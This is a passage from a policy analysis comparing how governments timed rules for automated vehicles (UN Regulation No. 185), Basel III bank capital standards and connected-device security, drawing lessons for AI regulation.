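A manufacturer first has to run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from development until the vehicle is retired. Auditors check the system periodically. The manufacturer also defines the conditions in which the vehicle may drive itself, such as the type of road, speed, weather and light.

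Next the manufacturer writes a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. For example, it might claim that its taxi can cope with a child stepping out between parked cars. It would break this claim down into the distance at which the sensors detect the child, the time the software needs to react and the braking distance at each permitted speed. Each figure would need evidence from simulation, a test track or public roads. The manufacturer must also show that its simulations are credible, since a simulated test is useful evidence only if the real sensors would respond to a child in the same way.

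After sale, the manufacturer must monitor how its vehicles perform and report serious safety events to the authorities. The vehicles must record safety-relevant data. The general requirement is that the system drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

The rules contain few numbers. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the draft, quotes requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" (ADS stands for automated driving system) but finds no quantitative thresholds for performance. This may look evasive, but there is a statistical reason for it. Suppose that human drivers cause *r* deaths per mile. A system that is exactly as dangerous would still drive *N* miles without a death with probability

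*e*^(−*rN*).

This probability falls below 5 percent when *N* reaches about 3/*r*. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that, at the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. No manufacturer can drive that far before it has permission to sell, and a major change to the software would arguably restart the count.

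One way around the problem is to count events that happen more often than deaths. In October 2026 the European Commission showed the UN's drafting group a test of such indicators on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Following distance distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. But the recordings come from an American study of human drivers, and software may fail in different ways.

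The lack of thresholds makes mutual recognition riskier. If one authority accepts a weak safety case, the vehicle can enter every country that applies the regulation. Article 4 of the 1958 Agreement lets a country stop sales of vehicles that don't meet a technical requirement until the fault is corrected. A country can easily show that a brake misses a required stopping distance, but it is much harder to show that another authority misjudged what risk is reasonable.

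### When the regulation takes effect

Reports differ on the regulation's starting date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put it about a month after the vote. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the suppliers' association CLEPA, gave an expected date of late 2026 or early 2027. The secretary of the responsible UN working party told AFP it would be January 2027.

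As of early December 2026, Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives the parties to the 1958 Agreement six months to object. Unless more than one fifth of them do, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force when that period ends, about 30 January 2027. AFP counted 62 parties, so thirteen would have to object. That is unlikely, since more than half of the parties took part in the June vote and all of those voted in favour. The global technical regulation has existed since that vote, but only as a model rule.

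### Countries that legislated first

Several governments made their own rules while the UN was still drafting.

| Law | Start | Who gives permission | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's Act on Autonomous Driving | July 2021 | federal vehicle authority for the vehicle, state authority for the area | a human supervisor who can switch the vehicle off remotely, stored driving data, the ability to stop safely unaided |
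| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | September 2022 | type-approval authority | safety management system, several kinds of tests, reports after sale |
| Japan's revised Road Traffic Act | April 2023 | public safety commission of the prefecture | an operating plan, a person in charge of supervising the service |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | passed in May 2024, full application planned for late 2027 | government authorises the vehicle and licenses the operator | safety at least equal to careful and competent human drivers, a company answerable for how the vehicle drives |

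Germany was about five and a half years ahead of the UN regulation, the EU more than four and Japan nearly four. Britain passed its Act early but chose to write the detailed rules afterwards, so its lead will have disappeared by the time the Act fully applies.

These laws were cautious. At first, the EU approved driverless vehicles only in small series, which for cars means at most 1,500 of each type per year. Japan's first licensed Level 4 service, which needs no driver to take over, carried passengers along a two-kilometre path in the town of Eiheiji at 12 km/h. It had to stop for several months after one of its carts touched an unattended bicycle in October 2023. A service this small and slow does little harm if the rule turns out to be wrong, and regulators can still learn from it.

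Much of what these laws required also appears in the UN text. The EU's 2022 regulation already required a safety management system, a mix of simulated and real tests, and reporting after sale. Britain's Act and the UN rules hold vehicles to almost the same standard of human driving. But ideas moved in both directions, and national and international drafters were often the same people. The comparison with a competent and careful driver was already in UN Regulation No. 157, which since January 2021 has allowed some cars to drive themselves in slow motorway traffic. UN working groups had also published their combination of audits and tests before the EU adopted its regulation.

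The UN rules left out other early provisions. In a footnote, the EU's regulation suggested an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of driving. At 30 miles an hour, that is one death per 300 million miles, about a third of the American rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The UN rules have no such figure. They also leave much about remote supervision undecided, although Germany and Japan made it central. In October 2026 Britain was still proposing that the UN group agree on definitions for four kinds of remote support, from switching a vehicle off to driving it remotely.

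### What had to be rewritten

The early laws created less rework than the argument for waiting implies. Germany and Japan can keep their laws because the 1958 Agreement allows national rules alongside a UN regulation, though they must also accept vehicles with a UN approval. The burden falls mainly on manufacturers with a national approval, which need a new one to sell abroad but can reuse much of their evidence. In the first section's model of waiting, the treaty keeps *K*, the cost of later alignment, fairly low. It is too early to measure that cost because nobody can yet apply for an approval under Regulation No. 185.

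The larger job was revising the old UN regulations, many of which assumed a person behind the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs reports that by June 2026 expert groups had prepared 92 amendments to 88 regulations so that they also fit vehicles without manual controls. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) confirms that the forum adopted them along with the new regulation. This work would have been necessary whether or not any country had legislated early.

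China avoided most of the rework by drafting its own standard alongside the UN regulation. It told the UN working party in January 2026 that its national rule was based on the draft global text, with more detailed provisions. It published the finished standard on 30 July, five weeks after the vote. The standard is mandatory and covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, so manufacturers cannot keep building old designs indefinitely. The EU gave up that protection when it exempted existing high-risk AI systems.

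The United States had no federal rule to rewrite and may not get one soon. In January, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) invited public comments on the draft and acknowledged that rule-making is expected to follow the vote, as it was for the pedestrian rule. Sidley's lawyers nevertheless thought the United States would almost certainly not adopt the text as law. One obstacle is that American standards must be objective, while a safety case leaves room for judgement. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. The proposed topics include safety management systems and safety cases, so the UN's ideas may reach American companies without binding them.

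The common text itself already needs corrections. By October 2026 Britain had found requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no matching provision for assessing them, and assessments with no matching requirement. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group pointed out that the regulation does not clearly define when the car begins to hand control back to the driver. Japan wants the group to consider systems in which a single AI model handles the whole task, from seeing the road to deciding what to do. Investigators may find it hard to work out why such a model caused a crash. The group plans this second phase for 2026 to 2028. A government that waits for a final text would have to wait again, as FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) implies by calling the rules the beginning of an evolving framework. (FIA represents motoring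 clubs.)

### Crashes in the years without a common rule

American states took different approaches. Nevada passed the first law on self-driving cars in 2011. California requires companies to get permits for testing and for carrying passengers, and to report their collisions. Arizona invited companies in with few conditions.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The employee assigned to watch the road had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators found that the software never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They also criticised Uber's risk management procedures and Arizona's weak oversight. An audited safety management system of the kind the UN now requires might have exposed the design flaw before the car went on a public road,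 although a careless audit could have missed it.

The second well-known case happened under California's stricter system. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, and dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because it believed the company had withheld information. The permit system let the state take the vehicles off the road quickly, though it had not prevented the injury.

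At the federal level, NHTSA can demand a recall if a vehicle has a dangerous defect, even where no specific standard exists. In December 2025 Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles after some drove past stopped school buses. Because general law of this kind works after the fact, Waymo fixed the fault only after children had been exposed to it.

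The statistics are more favourable than these cases. In 2025 Waymo's researchers published a comparison covering 56.7 million driverless miles in four cities. They reported 85 percent fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had on comparable roads, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. If these figures are roughly right, an approval system that kept Waymo's cars off the road until 2027 would have increased injuries.

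The study calls for caution, partly because the company analysed its own fleet and chose where and when to drive. Police records miss many minor human crashes, so the researchers had to adjust for them. At the average American rate, human drivers would have caused only about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so the study cannot show whether the cars prevent deaths. It also covers only one careful company, so it is weak evidence about competitors that the same permissive law would let in.

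Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but not the number of miles driven, so the public data alone cannot be used to calculate crash rates. NHTSA has since streamlined the requirements to reduce the burden on companies, so newer crash counts are not directly comparable with older ones.

### What the UN learned from countries that did not wait

Robotaxi fleets in the United States and China more than doubled in 2025, to about 8,000 vehicles in more than two dozen cities, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by AFP. If each vehicle drove 40,000 miles a year (a made-up figure), the fleets would cover 320 million miles annually. That is more than the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, although it is divided among several companies and many versions of their software. If every country had waited for the UN, the drafters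 would have lacked this experience and had to rely on simulations, test tracks and cars with a safety driver.

Some of it did reach the negotiations. In Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), China's industry ministry says that it shared testing and real-world data and made dozens of technical proposals on subjects such as driving tasks and validation methods. The ministry has an interest in stressing its own role, and it does not say which clauses the data changed. It is equally hard to link American crashes to particular clauses. But the Cruise accident shows that pulling over after a collision is dangerous when someone is under the car, which a drafter could easily overlook. In September 2026 Britain gave the UN group a list of open questions about what a vehicle should do once it has stopped after a fault or a collision.

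Practical experience probably also helped the drafters settle on a safety case. A committee fixing a pass-or-fail test in 2018 might well have chosen a short list of scenarios, which manufacturers could then have tuned their software to pass. The need to monitor vehicles after sale is easier to accept when experienced companies are still finding faults such as the one with the school buses.

Waiting still made sense for some countries. A small state with no car industry and few experts could keep driverless vehicles off its roads with little loss, then adopt a tested rule and rely on approvals granted abroad. It could do so only because other countries had allowed the vehicles earlier, exposing people such as Herzberg, who was killed by a test vehicle, to the risks.

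The UN could have learned what it needed without that harm. It needed records of what happened on the road, which a regulator can obtain through a permit that limits where vehicles drive and requires the operator to report every crash. Arizona at first allowed vehicles on the road with few such conditions, while Japan's approach produced a useful finding from a 12 km/h incident involving an unattended bicycle.

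## Bank capital rules and waiting for the United States

Banks have had international capital standards since 1988. The Basel Committee agreed on the latest package in December 2017, but several governments delayed applying it because they did not know what the United States would do.

A bank funds its loans and investments with borrowed money, such as deposits, and with capital, which is mostly its shareholders' money. Losses use up the capital first, so a bank with 100 billion euros of assets and 5 billion of capital can lose 5 billion before its depositors are at risk. Regulators set a minimum because shareholders and managers would often choose to hold less. Shareholders expect a higher return than depositors, so banks regard capital as expensive and may charge customers more when regulators make them hold more of it. A government that sets a higher requirement than its rivals may therefore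 fear that foreign banks will undercut its own. The fear is greatest for trading in shares, bonds and derivatives, because a company in Milan can buy a currency contract from a bank in New York as easily as from one in Paris.

### A standard that binds nobody

The Basel Committee's members come from 27 jurisdictions and decide by consensus. Its standards have no legal force of their own, but under its *Charter* members commit to enacting each one by a deadline the Committee sets. The standards are minimums, so members may set stricter rules. A member that can't adopt a standard word for word should seek "the greatest possible equivalence".

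The Basel Committee cannot punish a member that misses the deadline, but it regularly publishes which jurisdictions have adopted which standards. Reviewers from other members also compare each jurisdiction's rules with the agreed text and grade them. According to the Committee's *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions* (2025), the reviewers have finished this work for the older capital and liquidity rules and began reviewing the newest capital rules in 2025.

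This is stricter than the 1998 vehicle treaty, under which a late country only reports on itself. But a bad grade may not lead to any change in the rules. In December 2014, reviewers rated the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-worst of four grades, partly because the EU exempted banks' derivatives contracts with ordinary companies from one of the requirements. The EU has kept that exemption.

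### The 2017 package and its dates

After the 2008 financial crisis, the first Basel III standards raised the amount and quality of capital that banks must hold. The final package mainly changed how banks measure risk. A bank's capital requirement is a percentage of its risk-weighted assets, in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. Large banks may calculate the weights with their own models, which gives them a reason to prefer models that make their assets look safe.

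The Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* (2017) sets out the remedy, an output floor. A bank that uses its own models to calculate risk-weighted assets may not go below 72.5 percent of the figure from the Committee's standard formulas. If the formulas give 100 billion euros and the bank's models give 60 billion, the bank must use 72.5 billion. With a capital requirement of 10 percent, it then needs 7.25 billion of capital instead of 6 billion.

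The Committee had adopted new rules for trading, known as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, in January 2016. The crisis had shown that banks held too little capital against falls in market prices, and the rules were meant to correct this. They had technical faults, so the Committee moved their start from 2019 to 2022, to coincide with the rest of the package, and published a corrected version in January 2019. Until then, the delay was an ordinary wait for an unfinished standard.

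In March 2020 the Basel Committee's oversight body deferred Basel III implementation to 1 January 2023 so that banks and supervisors could concentrate on the pandemic, and gave banks until 2028 to reach the full output floor. The Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision announce deferral of Basel III implementation* (2020) repeats the 2017 expectation of "full, timely and consistent" adoption. By May 2024, after the new implementation date had passed, the Basel Committee (2024) was asking members to adopt the standards in full, consistently and "as soon as possible".

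| Jurisdiction | Credit risk and output floor | Trading-book rules |
|---|---|---|
| Basel timetable | January 2023 | January 2023 |
| Canada | 2023 | by January 2024 |
| Switzerland | January 2025 | January 2025 |
| European Union | January 2025 | January 2027, with relief until the end of 2029 |
| Britain | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for banks' own models |
| United States | no final rule | no final rule |

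These are starting dates, and some of the rules take effect in stages. Progress since 2023 has been uneven. By 30 September 2026, three quarters of the Basel Committee's member jurisdictions had published final rules (Basel Committee, 2026). A year earlier, the credit-risk rules were in force in around 80 percent of them but the trading-book rules in nearly 40 percent, according to the Committee's *RCAP on timeliness*. A single EU decision probably explains most of this gap, because the count includes eight EU countries separately. The gap is therefore weak evidence that governments hesitate most where business moves most easily.

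### What the governments did

The EU enacted the trading-book rules in two stages. A 2019 law required banks to report the results of the new calculation but did not require them to hold the corresponding capital. A second law, which took effect in July 2024, was to make the calculation binding from January 2025. It let the Commission postpone these rules by up to two years, and soften them for up to three, if other countries' delays or deviations put European banks at a disadvantage.

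The Commission used the whole two years, postponing the date first to January 2026 and then to January 2027. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) explains that in June 2024 the United States had neither applied the standards nor "been sufficiently clear about when or how it would be ready". It describes the second postponement as the Commission's "final possibility" to delay the rules.

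The date therefore stays the same, but the Commission has used its other power to remove most of the effect. Under the measures it adopted on 4 June 2026, until 31 December 2029 a bank whose requirement would rise may apply a multiplier that offsets the increase. If the old method required 1 billion euros and the new one 1.25 billion, a multiplier of 0.8 would bring the requirement back to 1 billion. Banks recalculate the multiplier every three months. They will have to run the new calculation from January 2027, and supervisors will see the results, but a bank that uses the multiplier will not have to hold more capital against trading losses than before.

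Britain postponed the whole package. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, had first planned to start in January 2025 and then in July 2025. In September 2024 it moved the date to January 2026, and in January 2025 it moved it again, to January 2027. The PRA said the last delay allowed "more time for greater clarity to emerge" about American plans, but it also cited "competitiveness and growth considerations".

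The British delay was better designed than most. The PRA shortened the transitional periods so that the rules would still apply in full on 1 January 2030, the date it originally proposed. It then published its final rules in January 2026, two months before the Americans published their latest draft. Only the rules on market risk models still depend on the United States. Banks may keep their existing models until January 2028 so that Britain can align with the American rules if it wants to, as a regulator explained in a discussion summarised by Eurofi (2026).

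Switzerland applied the package, including the trading-book rules, on 1 January 2025. It had a strong reason not to wait, since the collapse of Credit Suisse in 2023 had left it with a single global bank, UBS, that was very large for the country.

The United States was slow because its regulators disagreed about how much capital American banks should hold, not because it was waiting for other countries. Regulators published a first proposal in July 2023, which banks fought hard, and the Federal Reserve announced a milder plan in September 2024. A third version followed on 19 March 2026, under new leadership. According to Banking Dive, Michael Barr, who had led the two earlier attempts, was the only one of the Fed's seven board members to vote against it. Schroeder (2026), in *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*, reported on 1 December that Michelle Bowman, who now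 leads the Fed's supervision of banks, expects the final vote in December.

### How two countries can wait for each other

Suppose two countries, A and B, are considering the same capital rule. A country that adopts it makes its own banks safer, which is worth 3 billion euros a year after costs. If only one country adopts it, that country also loses banking business worth 5 billion, of which 2 billion goes to the other country and the rest elsewhere. The table uses these invented figures, with country A's result first in each cell and country B's second.

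| | B adopts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **A waits** | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

Both countries do best if both adopt. But if A expects B to wait, A should wait as well, because zero is better than losing 2 billion. B reasons in the same way, so they can remain stuck although neither objects to the rule. If A thinks that B will adopt with probability *q*, then A should adopt only if

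3*q* − 2(1 − *q*) > 2*q*,

which means that *q* must be greater than two thirds. A government that is 60 percent sure of its rival will wait, even though it wants the rule and thinks its rival probably does too.

In this situation, clarity is valuable, and the PRA's reason makes sense. A credible American promise to adopt the rule would raise *q* and could make adopting the better choice. But small changes in the figures change the conclusion. If the country that waits gained 4 billion from its rival's adoption, it would prefer to wait even when it was certain that the rival would adopt, and clarity would not help. If a country that adopted alone lost only 2 billion, it would still gain 1 billion overall and should adopt whatever the other did. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much business moves.

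The example also treats the rule as fixed, but the United States was still deciding how strict its version would be. A government that waits for a larger rival then may adopt the rival's version instead of the one both agreed to in Basel.

### How much capital was at stake

Official estimates of the package's effect vary widely. Forvis Mazars' *The Basel Committee finalises the Basel III agreements* reports a 2017 estimate that European banks' requirements would rise by 12.9 percent. In September 2024, the PRA estimated that requirements for major British banks would eventually rise by less than 1 percent. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) gives the Fed's earlier figures as 16 percent for all affected bank groups under the 2023 proposal and 9 percent for the very largest under the 2024 plan. These estimates cover different banks, years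 and measures of capital, so they show only the rough size of the change.

In *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*, Fed staff members Aiken, Barger and colleagues (2026) estimate how the 2026 proposal would change capital requirements for the largest and most international American banks. The Basel part alone would raise requirements by 1.4 percent, but the Fed also wants to reduce the surcharge for banks whose failure could damage the whole financial system, which would lower them by 3.8 percent. Changes to the annual stress tests, in which the Fed estimates a bank's losses in a severe recession, would lower them by another 2.4 percent. In total, requirements would fall by 4.8 percent.

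The staff combine these measures because the stress tests and the new Basel rules partly cover the same risks, so a bank could have to hold capital twice against the same trading loss. That is a fair argument for adjusting the stress tests, but it does not explain the lower surcharge. The staff justify that separately, arguing that the surcharge has grown faster than the risk.

Governor Michael Barr, who dissented, counts more than twenty ways the American draft materially departs from Basel and would lower capital requirements (*Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, 2026). One is in the trading-book rules, where Basel uses a standard formula to set a minimum for the requirement a bank calculates with its own models. The American draft drops that minimum and makes the formula's result a maximum. Barr puts the total reduction for the biggest banks at 60 billion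 dollars, including an earlier easing of a separate limit on their borrowing. Aiken and colleagues describe the same draft as generally consistent with the Basel standards.

The PRA's estimate weakens Britain's case for delay. If the rules would eventually raise major banks' capital requirements by less than 1 percent on average, adopting them first would not have cost those banks much on average. The overall benefit would have been small too, although requirements would change more at some individual banks.

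### Whether early adopters lost business

The European Commission's memorandum accompanying its June 2026 measures lists Canada and Japan as countries that applied the trading-book rules early, but does not report that either lost business. The Commission argues that business could move because banks can easily offer trading services across borders. That risk is plausible, but by 2026 the Commission had more than two years of Canadian experience to examine, and an estimate of the lost business would make it easier to defend a postponement meant to prevent it.

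Older research shows that some business does move. In a 2014 article, Shekhar Aiyar, Charles Calomiris and Tomasz Wieladek studied British banks between 1998 and 2007, when the British regulator set a different capital requirement for each bank. Banks lent less when their requirement rose, and branches of foreign banks, which the requirements did not cover, replaced about a third of the lost lending. The study covers lending within Britain, and trading probably moves more easily.

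The American experience suggests otherwise. Since 2016 the largest American banks have had to meet a capital surcharge calculated by a stricter method than Basel's, and in the following years they gained ground on European banks in investment banking. A strong home economy and weak rivals probably explain most of that gain, but the stricter surcharge evidently did not prevent it.

Early adopters face one disadvantage unrelated to undercutting. Under the trading-book rules, a bank that uses its own models needs enough observed prices for each risk, and has to hold more capital where prices are scarce. The Commission notes that data companies have been slow to develop products to fill the gaps because so few banks worldwide use the new models. Each country that delays keeps the market for this data smaller, which makes the rules more expensive for countries that have adopted them.

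### The old rules and the chain of delays

Regulators defend the postponements by noting that banks still had to meet the existing capital rules. When the Committee deferred the package in 2020, it reasoned that the delay should not weaken banks' capital strength because the new standards complemented the first Basel III standards. In the EU, the older market-risk rules continue to apply until the new ones start (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025). According to Aiken and colleagues, large American banks have more than doubled their capital since the crisis, adding more than a trillion dollars.

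This is a good defence of the system as a whole, but it is weaker for the trading book, because the Committee wrote the new rules after finding the old ones inadequate. Regulators had corrected the worst faults by the end of 2011 but still thought a full replacement was necessary.

The absence of a disaster during the delay does not prove that waiting was safe, either. If the chance of a trading crisis that the new rules would have contained is 3 percent a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one in the four years from 2023 to 2027 is

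1 − 0.97⁴ ≈ 11 percent.

Such a delay would do no harm about eight times in nine. Unlike the EU's high-risk AI rules, however, a capital requirement covers the assets a bank already holds, so no products remain exempt because of the delay once the requirement applies in full.

Critics reply that each delay encourages another. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), Barr warned in February 2025 that when the United States fails to keep its commitments, other countries worry about a level playing field and an international "race to the bottom" follows. The dates fit this account. Britain announced its latest postponement in January 2025. In February Canada, which had adopted the rules early, stopped raising its output floor until further notice because of uncertainty about other countries. In June the Commission postponed the trading-book rules again, citing a lack of progress in other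 countries, which by then included Britain because it was waiting for the United States.

The order of the delays doesn't show whether governments influenced each other, since each may have been reacting only to the United States. The EU's relief measures are better evidence, because the Commission repeatedly justifies them by pointing to similar changes in other jurisdictions, for instance when it suspends the consequences of a test that banks' models often fail. So deviations from the standards have spread as well as delays. AFME, the banks' European lobby group, welcomed the relief measures and specifically praised the multiplier (AFME 2026).

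However, most members did adopt the package, and Britain published its rules without waiting for a final American text. Governments face pressure to copy a rival's delay, but they can resist it, and fixed limits seem to help. The EU's two-year limit ended the postponements, although the Commission then used its power to soften the rules. Britain has so far kept its end date of 2030 each time it has changed the start date.

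### Whether AI has an existing floor

British ministers' reluctance to legislate on AI before the United States does resembles the PRA's position, but much more regulation is already in place when a bank regulator waits. Before a new capital rule applies, every bank already has a licence, a numerical capital requirement and a supervisor to whom it reports regularly. The supervisor can order a single bank to hold more capital without a new law or evidence that a customer has suffered.

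General laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, set some minimum standards for AI used in recruitment and lending, and lenders also have a financial supervisor. But these laws mostly take effect after the harm is done, and a rejected applicant may never learn that a program treated them unfairly. No authority receives regular figures on the error rates of recruitment software the way bank supervisors receive figures on trading losses. The regulators' defence therefore applies fairly well to lending but only partly to recruitment.

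The banking example hardly applies to the most capable general models in a country such as Britain, where developers submit to testing voluntarily. If a developer refused, no existing requirement would replace the one that ministers had postponed. General criminal and liability law would still apply, but neither specifies how much testing is enough before release.

A government worried about its rivals could still copy the EU's first step on the trading book, which was to require reports before it required capital. AI developers could report test results and serious incidents to a regulator while governments negotiate limits on what models may do. Reporting costs a company much less than changing or withholding a product, so it gives the company little reason to leave. It would also give the regulator some of the information a bank supervisor already has.

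## Security rules for connected devices

Before 2024, no British or EU product rule stopped a company from selling thousands of internet-connected cameras with the same password. In 2016, malicious software called Mirai tried about sixty common factory logins, took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, recorders and routers, and used them to flood other companies' servers with traffic. Most owners noticed nothing, so buyers had little reason to pay for better security and manufacturers had little reason to provide it.

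When Britain and the EU decided to act on the security of connected devices, no suitable standard existed. Britain wrote a voluntary code, had it made into a standard, and turned three of its points into law. The EU set broad security requirements for radio equipment, which includes almost anything with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, and postponed them when the standards were late. The standards for its later and wider Cyber Resilience Act are also late, but the EU has not moved the legal deadlines. The UN's vehicle forum faced the same problem with cars.

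| Rule | Supporting standard ready | Start first planned | Actual or current start |
|---|---|---|---|
| British device regulations | June 2020 | April 2024 | April 2024 |
| EU radio equipment rules | January 2025, with restrictions | August 2024 | August 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | not needed | September 2026 | September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main requirements | none cited by November 2026 | December 2027 | December 2027 |
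| UN Regulation No. 155, new vehicle types in the EU | August 2021 | July 2022 | July 2022 |

### Three British duties

The British government published its code of practice for consumer devices in October 2018. The first three of its thirteen guidelines called for an end to default passwords, a public contact for reporting security flaws, and regular software updates. Britain took the text to ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, which issued a specification based on it in February 2019 and a full European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020.

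The code alone did not change most manufacturers' practices. In worldwide surveys by the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, the share of consumer device makers with a public policy for receiving reports of flaws rose from less than a tenth in 2018 to just over a quarter in 2022. Publishing a contact address costs almost nothing, so a lack of technical guidance cannot explain why so many had not published one.

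Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022. The Act let ministers set the detailed requirements, and they signed the regulations on 14 September 2023, according to techUK's *The PSTI Act for Consumer IOT*. The UK Government's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023) took effect on 29 April 2024 and contain three duties.

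The first rule requires each password to be unique to the individual product or chosen by the user. A manufacturer may not number its passwords in sequence, such as "password1" and "password2", take them from public information, or derive them from a serial number without proper encryption. When all cameras of a model share a password, one correct guess opens every one of them. Eight random characters drawn from 26 letters and ten digits allow 36⁸ possible passwords, or about 2.8 trillion, so Mirai's sixty guesses would have about one chance in 47 billion of opening any given camera.

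The second duty is to publish a contact for reporting security problems and to state when the person reporting one will get an acknowledgement and status updates. The third is to publish the date until which the manufacturer will provide security updates. The manufacturer may later extend that period but not shorten it.

### Why a long standard was unnecessary

An inspector can check all three duties without a laboratory by comparing the passwords of two cameras and reading the manufacturer's website. These checks don't require an agreed scale or threshold, which standards committees tend to spend their time working out. California banned shared default passwords in January 2020, before EN 303 645 existed.

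The British regulations still use standards. A manufacturer counts as complying if it meets a few named provisions of EN 303 645. For the contact duty, it may instead follow parts of ISO/IEC 29147, an international standard on disclosing security flaws. So Britain used an international standard where a relevant one existed, much as the WTO agreement calls for, without waiting for one that covered everything. The regulations name the 2020 edition of EN 303 645, so ETSI's 2024 revision did not change the law. This keeps ministers in control, but they have to update the reference themselves.

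Britain regulated first and aligned with other countries later. Since 4 December 2025, the British regulations have also treated a product with a current security label from Japan or Singapore as meeting the three duties. Australia has applied nearly the same duties since March 2026. Britain's early rule seems to have made agreement with these countries easier, because they had a short text to compare with their own.

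The duties are modest, however. The regulations set no minimum period for updates, so a company can comply by clearly stating that it will provide them for one month. They restrict the passwords a device can have but do not expressly require it to have one. They also omit most of EN 303 645, including its provisions on encrypted communication, and exempt some products, including laptops. Britain was not especially fast either. The duties began almost four years after the standard was ready, and ministers and Parliament, rather than ETSI, were responsible for that delay.

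### The EU's one-year postponement

The European Commission chose broader requirements. Cooley's *New EU rules on cybersecurity adopted under the Radio Equipment Directive* (2022) summarises the Commission's concern that smart appliances, wearables and connected toys were open to attack and data theft. In October 2021 the Commission decided that such products must not harm the network and must protect personal data and privacy, as well as protect users from fraud. The duties were to start on 1 August 2024.

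These requirements state a goal without a method, so manufacturers needed a standard far more than they did in Britain. The Commission could not have copied the British password rule, because the directive let it choose which products each broad requirement would cover but not write narrower requirements.

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in August 2022, with a deadline of 30 September 2023. The two bodies asked for at least nine more months, and in July 2023 the Commission postponed the start of the rules to 1 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2444* (2023) says that the subject was very complex and the standards were the first of their kind, which are much like the reasons the Commission later heard about AI. The Commission acknowledged that manufacturers did not have to use harmonised standards, but wrote that complying without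 them would be "very cumbersome".

CAICT's *The European Commission has incorporated EN 18031 into the harmonized standard* explains that a manufacturer that follows standards the Commission has cited may declare compliance itself, while one that does not needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent assessor. CEN and CENELEC finished the three EN 18031 standards in August 2024, and the Commission cited them on 30 January 2025. Under the original date, every manufacturer covered by the rules would have needed a notified body for six months. The postponement avoided this and gave firms another six months to apply the standards.

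The one-year delay to the EU's security rules for radio equipment also did less lasting harm than the postponement of the AI Act. The rules apply to each unit when the manufacturer first sells it, so from August 2025 a new camera had to comply even if its design dated from 2022. Cameras sold during the extra year are exempt, but they will eventually break or go out of use.

### What the extra year produced

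EN 18031 has one part for internet-connected equipment in general, one for devices that process personal data, including toys, baby monitors and wearables, and one for devices that handle money. The Commission found faults in all three. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025) therefore limits the presumption of conformity:

- A product gets no presumption if its user may choose not to set and use a password. This restriction applies to all three parts.
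- A toy or childcare product gets none if parents or guardians cannot control access. The standard listed several kinds of access control, and some of them might not allow this.
- For devices that handle money, the standard's criteria for secure updates give no presumption. It let manufacturers choose among digital signatures, secure communication, access control and other methods, and the Commission thought none of these sufficient alone.

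The sections headed "rationale" and "guidance" give no presumption either, since they contain explanations and not specifications.

After two years of work, the committee's text still had a gap on passwords, the most basic point in device security. Legislators in California and Britain had already dealt with that point in a few lines. More time doesn't guarantee a stricter text, because committee members often find it easiest to agree on a clause that leaves manufacturers free to choose.

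Citing the standards with restrictions was still sensible. Most of the text was usable, and sending it back could have led to a second postponement. Manufacturers could follow the unrestricted parts and needed a notified body only where a restriction applied. The Commission also issued *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024* before the duties began. It could take the same approach with a late AI standard that is sound on most points.

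The European Commission (2026) has repealed the radio rules from 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act takes over, so that manufacturers will not face two sets of security requirements at once. The radio rules will have applied for just over 28 months. Much of the work will carry over, because the standards bodies are building the new general standards on EN 18031.

### The Cyber Resilience Act keeps its dates

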